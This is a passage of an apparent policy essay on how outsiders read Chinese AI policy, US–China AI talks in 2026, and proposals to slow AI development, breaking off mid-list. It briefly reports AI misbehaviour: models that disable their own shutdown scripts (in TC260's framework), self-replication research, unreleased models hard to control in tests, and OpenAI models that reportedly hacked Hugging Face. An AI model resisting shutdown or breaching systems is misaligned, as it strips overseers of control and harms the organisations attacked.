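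### Ranking the sources

Outsiders cannot attend the meetings where Chinese leaders discuss AI, so they study what different institutions publish. The table lists these sources in rough order of political authority.

| Source | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and summaries of Politburo meetings | Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | The priorities officials have to work from | What happens when those priorities conflict |
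| Party journals | The Qiushi warning | Ideas the Party will circulate under its own name | Whether the leadership has adopted them |
| Ministry and regulator documents | TC260's safety framework | What officials may soon require | Whether anyone will enforce it |
| State media | Global Times on Amodei | The message for the public or for foreigners | What officials say in private |
| Scholars | Zeng Yi on superintelligence | Arguments that officials could hear | Whether officials agree |
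| Company interviews | Zhipu on its next model | What managers want investors and staff to believe | Unpublished tests and research plans |

The most authoritative sources are usually the least specific. In the July speech, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A ministry could use this sentence to justify almost any rule. TC260 has far less authority than Xi, but its framework describes models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which shows much more clearly what someone in the system is worried about.

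Xi's sentence about loss of control also gives quite a different impression on its own than it does in the context of the speech. According to the state news agency's commentary, Xinhua (2026), *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步*, Xi made four main points, and safety and control came second, after openness and innovation. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A Qiushi website commentary (2026), *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, expanded on the comparison, calling stability without speed stagnation and speed without stability recklessness. The risks it listed were biased algorithms, narrow information and misused data.

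Specialists often look for phrases that recur across documents. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* explains that the fullest public account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI is a Xinhua report whose language officials had carefully crafted. ChinaTalk compared that report with earlier documents and found that its language on preventing risk closely resembled CnAISDA's founding priorities. It concluded that the ideas of safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were reaching the top of the Party. This is plausible, since Xue had lectured at three Politburo study sessions. But CnAISDA has government backing, and its founders may have borrowed their language from officials.

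Xi called for AI emergency response at that same session, and TC260 issued emergency guidelines five months later. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* finds similar language from the State Council, TC260 and prominent academics. If the Qiushi warning is an early sign of policy, "intelligence explosion" should eventually appear in documents like these guidelines. The evidence would be stronger if those documents also imposed a duty on developers. Three weeks after the article, it is too early to tell.

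State newspapers carry a wider range of opinion than their editorials suggest. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's. Seven months later, Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as a Cold War playbook. State newspapers could evidently print the case for caution when a Chinese scientist made it and it came without a call for tighter chip controls.

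The official standing of social media accounts linked to state outlets is harder to judge. In September, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety talks might become another attempt to contain China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) treats this as a signal from Beijing. It may well be one, but a government can disown a social media post much more easily than a ministry's statement.

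Scholars are the easiest group for foreigners to misjudge. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of the most vocal on safety. Two of them, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Their positions make their views worth hearing, but profiles of vocal scientists cannot show how common those views are. An older and more sceptical post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, adds that Chinese scientists know which phrases help them publish in the West. This explains some of the language in their English papers, but not the warnings that scientists such as Yao have given to audiences in China.

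Outsiders may learn more from private meetings than from Qiushi, because participants can ask follow-up questions. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes discussions between Chinese and American experts on loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and what each side means by its terms.

Collections of encouraging quotations need careful reading because they obscure these differences. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, lists Xi, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, China's UN ambassador, Zeng and Xiao Qian in one short memo. Ding warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Because Ding is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, his warning is better evidence of official thinking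 than several of the scientists' statements together. The memo's purpose is to collect promising signals, so it leaves out the speeches about winning.

### The state security minister's different list

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen identified six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that he also warned about hostile use of AI against the country's institutions and ideology, and about weaknesses in critical systems.

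Chen's first concern was social stability, which he thought deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could ruin. His second was cyberattacks that collect sensitive personal information. He did not mention human extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of rogue AI with Beijing's more immediate fear that people will use AI to tear society apart.

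Chen had recent reason to worry about cyberattacks. Earlier that month Calif, a small security company in California, had shown how it could simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app much of China uses for daily life. Tencent has since mitigated the risk.

Chen's essay and the Qiushi article appeared nine weeks apart and describe very different dangers. Official opinion may have shifted between September and November, but a simpler explanation is that Chen runs an intelligence service and wrote about the threats it handles. By the usual ranking, his essay deserves plenty of weight because he is a serving minister, signed it, and commands an agency that can act on it. It helps predict what the Ministry of State Security will do about AI, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone else in Beijing worries about losing control of the technology.

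The difference matters for an agreement because Washington might promise to help prevent loss of control, but it would not promise to prevent a threat to the Party's hold on power. If Chen's list dominated Chinese thinking, Washington and Beijing would have much less to negotiate about.

### What gets lost in translation

The force of the Qiushi warning depends partly on how 智能爆发 is translated. The term can be read as "intelligence explosion", but Thibodeau reports that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". An explosion in the technical sense is a chain reaction in which each AI system builds a better one, whereas a burst could simply mean a lot of progress in a short time. The reference to human survival is alarming under either translation, but someone who reads "burst" has less reason to think the article is about recursive self-improvement.

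Several other terms cause similar trouble.

| Term | Weaker or more familiar meaning | Stronger or less familiar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 智能爆发 | A burst of rapid progress | A self-reinforcing intelligence explosion |
| 通用人工智能 | General-purpose AI | Artificial general intelligence, or AGI |
| "Human control" | People can stop or correct a system | People also keep their own judgement and power in an AI age |
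| "Emergency response" | Reacting after an accident | Prevention and early detection as well |
| "Super intelligence" | Washington's name for AI of any kind | AI far more capable than people |

The second term, 通用人工智能, has changed meaning. In 2017, readers could safely take it in Chinese policy as general-purpose AI. By 2026 that reading was no longer safe, because the new Five-Year Plan treated the term as a separate track from general-purpose large models, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Readers who still use the old translation would miss an official ambition to build AGI.

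"Human control" can also mislead outsiders because the phrase may mean something broader in China. The day before Xi's July speech, a leading Party theory journal published an essay on the subject. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* suggests that the essay's definition includes preserving human judgement and power, while Western safety debates focus more on the existential danger of superintelligence. It also notes that Xi distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which might reflect greater worry about AI systems that behave unpredictably. One adjective is weak evidence for this, although TC260 also uses "inherent" for risks that come from the technology itself.

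The newest source of confusion comes from the United States, where President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in September 2026, so a joint statement on super intelligence may now be about chatbots. China's Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly cautions that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from what foreign readers may have in mind.

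### What company leaders say about self-improvement

Chinese developers now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Amodei most. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea "a very plain" one. Neither remark shows how much AI already contributes to building these companies' models, and a start-up that needs investors has good reason to make its next model sound exciting. Still, executives who thought the process especially dangerous would probably not advertise it so casually.

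Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people across most tasks, but not that of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. The post follows up Thibodeau's earlier post, *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*. If the impression is right, it helps explain why the playbook doesn't transfer, because many Western safety arguments assume an AI much smarter than anyone trying to control it. An engineer who expects AI to level off near human ability can see AI self-improvement as a way to save on salaries.

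Two other accounts support Thibodeau. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which analysts wrote after visiting the World AI Conference in July, says that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as something godlike. ChinaTalk found that a growing number of Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but they generally do not picture a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

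Alibaba is an exception. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was ASI (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). Alibaba is one of the largest Chinese developers, so "not ASI-pilled" does not describe the whole industry. Thibodeau also warns that opinion on ASI can shift quickly, as it has in the West.

Some executives think the dangers have not reached China yet. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. Xu's point makes some sense for self-improvement, since less capable models contribute less to AI research, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks, where open Chinese models were already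 building working exploits.

The Qiushi article described a runaway process that could threaten humanity, while the people trying to build self-improving AI described the same process in interviews as ordinary engineering. A foreigner who took the article as the Chinese view would overestimate how worried the companies are, but one who relied on the interviews would miss that the Party had allowed a much darker view into its own journal.

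ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* shows how people with the same facts can disagree about Chinese ambitions. It presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the top laboratories think it is close, and whether investors are paying for it. A company can use the same chips for useful applications and AGI research, so public spending on computing is weak evidence for either side.

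### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation of its models. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. According to Chang and Hsiao's summary of the report, the evaluation concerned possible risks to public safety and social stability. Its scope, date and results remained unknown.

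Experts gave several reasons for keeping such work private. The Chinese authorities watch closely for threats from AI, so a company that announced a dangerous ability might draw scrutiny and damage confidence in its product. Chinese regulators and investors are also reluctant to accept models with a reputation for risk. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising.

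Under those incentives, two companies with identical test results could sensibly make opposite decisions about publishing them. An American developer that finds its model is good at hacking can present the result as proof of its technical lead and sense of responsibility, while a Chinese developer may expect only trouble from publishing it.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from outsiders and would fit almost any result. DeepSeek might have hidden alarming findings, or reassuring ones that it thought nobody would believe. It was not completely silent, since its paper in *Nature* that same month included safety tests of R1. Shanghai AI Laboratory had also named DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in its research on self-replication. Because state-backed researchers could discuss such dangers in public, commercial caution seems a better explanation for DeepSeek's silence than a general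 ban.

How much outsiders can infer about a developer's testing from its silence depends on how often developers that do test publish their results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 developers have tested their models for dangerous capabilities.

| If this many of the 50 testers publish | Silent developers that tested | Silent developers that did not | Chance that a silent developer tested |
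|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 44% |

In the first case, silence is strong evidence that a developer has not tested. In the second, silence only lowers the chance that the developer has tested from 50 to 44 per cent. The United States is closer to the first case, at least for its leading companies, and China in 2025 was probably closer to the second, so the small number of published Chinese results is weak evidence that Chinese developers tested little.

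The same reasoning does not support the claim that Chinese companies are secretly careful. In the second case, a silent developer is still slightly more likely to have skipped testing than to have done it. A confirmed evaluation at DeepSeek would not show that Moonshot or MiniMax ran one, and the evidence for DeepSeek's evaluation comes from anonymous sources.

DeepSeek has promised a model card with every general-purpose model. Anyone could see if a release came without one, so the company's silence could be more informative.

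Hidden models would be harder to notice than hidden tests. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sets out three possible outcomes for a Chinese model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. The developer might release it with little interference, the government might give access first to ministries and then to trusted companies, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries while the public heard only rumours. Foreign governments might not know much more than the public. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress.

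Yet Americans often build confident arguments on this thin information. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common one, which says that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. Thompson has often heard very intelligent people in the industry introduce their version with "I'm not a China expert, but". The argument depends on the claim that China won't slow down, and neither the silence of Chinese companies nor one article in Qiushi is enough to establish or refute that.

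### What outsiders miss in American companies

American companies also make their most important decisions in private. Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that in late November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly concerned that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. Axios had reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to control in internal tests. The public could not examine these models, see most of the test results or follow the argument over what to do with the models.

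Even so, more becomes public in the United States than in China. American employees took their worries to reporters, and Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which allowed Zhong to describe it in detail on a Party website. In the post that Zhang translated, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu broke off a passage about AI and communism, remarking that the rest might not get past the censors. If Liu held back a fairly optimistic thought about communism, a colleague with bad news about a model would presumably be even more careful.

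American openness has limits too, because companies choose most of what they disclose and reporters hear from the employees who want to talk. A Chinese official trying to verify that Anthropic had delayed training its next model would have little evidence beyond Anthropic's own announcement.

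## Government talks between China and the United States

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva six months earlier, and it went badly. According to Sheehan, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A Biden-era official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first showed no interest in the subject. The official says China became willing to talk after seeing that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead and that talking had little downside.

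The Trump administration initially dismissed AI safety, and formal talks stopped for two years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Xi told Trump in October 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI. But no dialogue followed until spring 2026.

### What the two sides agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the two sides would set up a "protocol" to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted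 at a broader agenda when he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

Bessent counted the AI talks among the trip's three most important achievements, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* placed AI among the critical issues that the summit addressed only lightly. Accounts of the meeting mentioned "standard guardrails", but The Next Web pointed out that the governments had not publicly agreed on what these would cover.

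Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. The two countries held the first round in New York just before Xi's state visit in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

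Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both include a dialogue to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", another exchange by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it line by line, which makes this the firmest agreement of the year.

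The talks in November are less well documented. On the 10th Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on the 19th, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The news aggregator BigGo Finance calls them "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and adds that the leaders talked about superintelligence without defining it.

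The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not list this as an agreement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May: purpose of the dialogue | Keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Bessent) | Promote AI's development and improve its governance (Foreign Ministry) |
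| September: name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| September: terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not on the list, which says "AI" throughout |
| September: new limits on AI | Leave AI "exactly where it is", which is also China's position (Trump) | Ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi) |
| November: guardrails | Leaders agreed that some are needed (Trump) | No mention of guardrails |
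| November: military AI | Humans must always be involved (Bessent) | No mention of military AI |

The military agreement in the last row is potentially the most important. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the summit and called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in wording that contains two different promises. The first is that people will be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that AI will not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone swarm that picks its own targets after an officer has launched the attack would break the first promise but not the second.

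Xi may well have agreed to one or the other, since it would extend what he told Biden about nuclear weapons. But Washington can hardly hold China to a promise that China has not published. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### The channel for AI incidents

The channel is the only result of the talks that would require officials to do something new. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the best argument for it in a May essay, which warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises the essay.

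If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's got into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers. An early call from Washington might stop them from retaliating and help the bank's engineers know what to look for. Both countries would want that call even if they agreed on nothing else about AI, because it wouldn't require either of them to give up chips or slow its companies down.

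Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear after the September summit which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

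Even when the two governments have a direct line, one side can decline to answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests that both know about this weakness.

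Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of, and the companies will usually know first. No binding Chinese rule clearly requires DeepSeek or Alibaba to report an unreleased model that has escaped from a test. In California, developers' incident reports go to the state rather than to the federal officials who would contact Beijing. Each government would therefore probably need a new domestic reporting rule before the channel could provide reliable warnings.

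### China's multilateral programme

China has also pursued international AI rules through the United Nations and by proposing a new organization. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". On the same day Premier Li Qiang addressed the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, where China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

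A year later Xi attended the conference for the first time. In his speech on 17 July 2026 he asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework", as well as laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. A country can do most of these things by itself. In the passages that MIRI quotes, Xi did not name a capability that no country should build.

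Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, made a more striking statement to the Security Council in July 2023, three years before this speech. He said mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and he asked for regulation to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He was describing the ability to stop an AI system in an emergency, which is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible until then.

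*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the new organisation was launched at the July 2026 conference with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. The conference chair's statement covered safety, with a call for cooperation against terrorists and criminal networks that abuse AI. Tsinghua CISS reports that some people in Washington see the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and mineral supplies.

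Sharing AI is hard to reconcile with slowing it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was objecting mainly to American chip controls, but a rule that stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of its best models would also deny Pakistan technology. If China agreed to such a rule with Washington, it would have to explain the decision to 28 partners who had joined to get better access.

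The United States has made it easy for China to support global AI rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. As long as the United States refuses such rules, China can support them without finding out how much they would burden its own developers.

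### Where the companies stand

No published account of the talks names a Chinese developer as a participant. The Foreign Ministry described a dialogue between governments, and the people known to have led it are a treasury secretary and a vice premier. Concordia AI noted in May that the format of participation was unclear, so companies may yet attend as advisers. For now, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers apparently aren't taking part. American developers aren't either, although they have been much more visible around the talks.

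Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before the White House summit. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them and a global alert system. Altman also wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, similar to what Bessent had just proposed to He Lifeng. Roytburg's report on the Council meeting mentions no Chinese executive, but Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, did bring up an open Chinese model. He said his team used it for defence when OpenAI's models hacked the company, because the safeguards on closed American models kept the team from using those.

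Anthropic released a report in May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. In it, the company argued that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the chip controls to get within a few months of American laboratories, as Fudan University notes in its analysis of the summit.

Chinese companies appear in the negotiations as buyers of American chips. Shortly before the May summit, the US government cleared about ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. None had been delivered by the summit. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

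Chinese AI companies have more to lose than American ones from the agenda that Bessent announced in May. Taken literally, an agreement to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors would end their open releases of frontier models, since a developer cannot choose who uses published weights. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University seems to have anticipated this. She wants the talks limited to high-risk issues and warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models in general.

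If Beijing made a promise on behalf of Chinese developers, it could enforce much of it quickly. For example, if it agreed that they would test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the Cyberspace Administration could add that test to the ones it already requires before a public launch. The government would need another instrument, possibly the new AI export controls, to cover weights published without a chatbot. Models kept for a company's own research would still be exempt.

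The US government has taken a softer approach with its own developers. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and a group of American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but they now have deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

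The closest Chinese equivalent to the accord is AIIA's industry pledge, whose signatories promised safety teams almost two years earlier but not outside auditors. The accord is more specific than anything in the US–China talks because it names companies, tasks and deadlines. However, it places no duty on Chinese companies, so an American developer that hires its auditor on time will have no assurance that Moonshot is doing the same. The two governments have announced no plan to connect the accord with their dialogue.

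### Whether the talks commit anyone

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the talks contain no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

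In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a summit with Xi, Chris McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with the strictest possible export controls. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators think more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, and they attribute Washington's interest in the September talks to fear of losing the AI race. The small number of H200 orders fits their prediction, although Bessent believes China's own chips are many years behind.

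Xiao also wants narrow talks, but because she thinks they could work. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposed four smaller steps: technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, a dialogue on terms and risk frameworks, and communication about incidents. Six months later the governments had agreed to communicate about incidents, and Bessent expected technical exchanges on safety testing. The governments were still using different names for the technology, which may slow the dialogue on terms.

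Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants red lines that both countries can accept. If Bessent's account of what happened in Shenzhen is right, the leaders have instead extended the statement's principle to other military decisions and left the details for later.

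Exchanges on testing could still fail over whose methods to use. Cai writes that China would accept a mutual exchange but would not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. American government testers have published several unflattering reports on Chinese models, so a Chinese official might suspect that "best practices" would lead to more such reports.

In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal business secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that neither side trusts the other to judge intent, and he expects the same difficulty with frontier AI. He suggests starting with one or two separate problems. The incident channel fits his advice better than "joint guardrails" do, because a country can tell whether it received a warning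 without guessing why the other side sent it.

Sheehan considers that the 2024 Geneva talks failed to deliver meaningful progress, while Concordia AI credits them with producing the nuclear statement later that year. Both may be right, since neither country was likely to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, so the statement required little of them. A working incident channel would require more. If a company lost control of an AI system, its government would have to admit this to its main rival, perhaps within hours.

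The channel is therefore a fair test of whether the talks are a real beginning. So far they have begun to address incidents, though that work is unfinished, but not the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An announcement of who will answer the channel and which incidents they must report would be worth more than another statement about human control.

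## What an agreement to slow AI would ask of Chinese developers

Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far not covered the speed of AI development, so no official has had to say what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do differently under a slowdown. Of four proposals from people outside government, the mildest would limit data centre construction but not research, while the strictest would bar DeepSeek from training another model as large as V3, which it released in December 2024.

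### Four proposals

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the American institute MIRI. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposed something much simpler in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, published on Continuations.

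| | Plan A | MIRI's treaty | Wenger's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Capabilities, under a ceiling that both countries raise together | The size of training runs, and research into better methods | Gigawatts of new data centres |
| Whom it binds | The US and China first, then other countries with large AI programmes | The US and China first, then as many countries as possible | The US and China, with others invited |
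| How the parties check | Joint audits of chip factories and data centres, and open research | Chip registers, inspectors on site, interviews, intelligence | Declared sites, chip accounting, inspections |
| What China gains | An enforced tie in a race it is losing | A veto equal to America's, and the end of the American lead | Time to build up demand at home |

The fourth proposal is mainly about how to get China to sign. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept permanent second place, so Washington should threaten "throttling" to bring it into a mutual pacing deal. The threat could accompany any of the limits in the table. Both countries would have to slow down, and China would gain relief from the throttling.

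Wenger's cap on new data centres is the easiest proposal to understand. He argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of computing capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it considerably. DeepSeek could keep training with the chips it has, but the cap would hinder China's plans to catch up. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) describes a national data-centre programme of about 2 trillion yuan over five years, which Bloomberg reported would use at least 80 per cent domestic chips. Trivium considers the sum small, at 400 billion yuan a year, but a cap would still shrink the market that Chinese chipmakers are counting on. It would also restrict China's use of its abundant electricity more directly than its supply of chips, which is already short.

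The MIRI treaty goes much further. It measures training in FLOP, the number of individual calculations a computer performs, and sets these limits:

- below 10²² FLOP, a developer may train freely
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval first
- above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model
- above 10²³, nobody may further train a model that existed before the treaty

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, so its next model could use at most a third as much. For a training run in the middle band, it would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could also block OpenAI's runs in that band. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty, that the treaty might have to last for decades, and that the political will for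 it does not exist.

Plan A would pause training and then let it resume. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would train their models in data centres that both governments audit. The limit on AI capabilities would rise until the mid-2030s, then stay at about the level of the most gifted people for roughly ten years while researchers worked on alignment. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms. This would be a smaller change for DeepSeek, which already publishes many of its methods, than for OpenAI.

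Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. Nobody has settled what happens when the regulators disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, cites an episode in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout at each other by phone until Xi agrees to ban it if America does too. A Chinese developer would therefore risk investing in research that the two presidents could later agree to ban. One of the plan's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas.

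Under Plan A, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its computers abroad before the other could seize them, which would be a severe penalty for breaking the agreement. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

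### The nine-to-one ratio

Whether either country would sign depends partly on what it could do with its computers during a slowdown. Parrack, in an October analysis for the research group Forethought, concludes that the United States can afford to slow down. Parrack would slow only the research, for instance by capping the computing power companies spend on it, while they continue to sell and use AI. The reasoning runs as follows:

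1. The United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.
2. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly buys researchers and experiments. The returns diminish, so 3.5 times the computing power gives perhaps 1.9 times the research speed.
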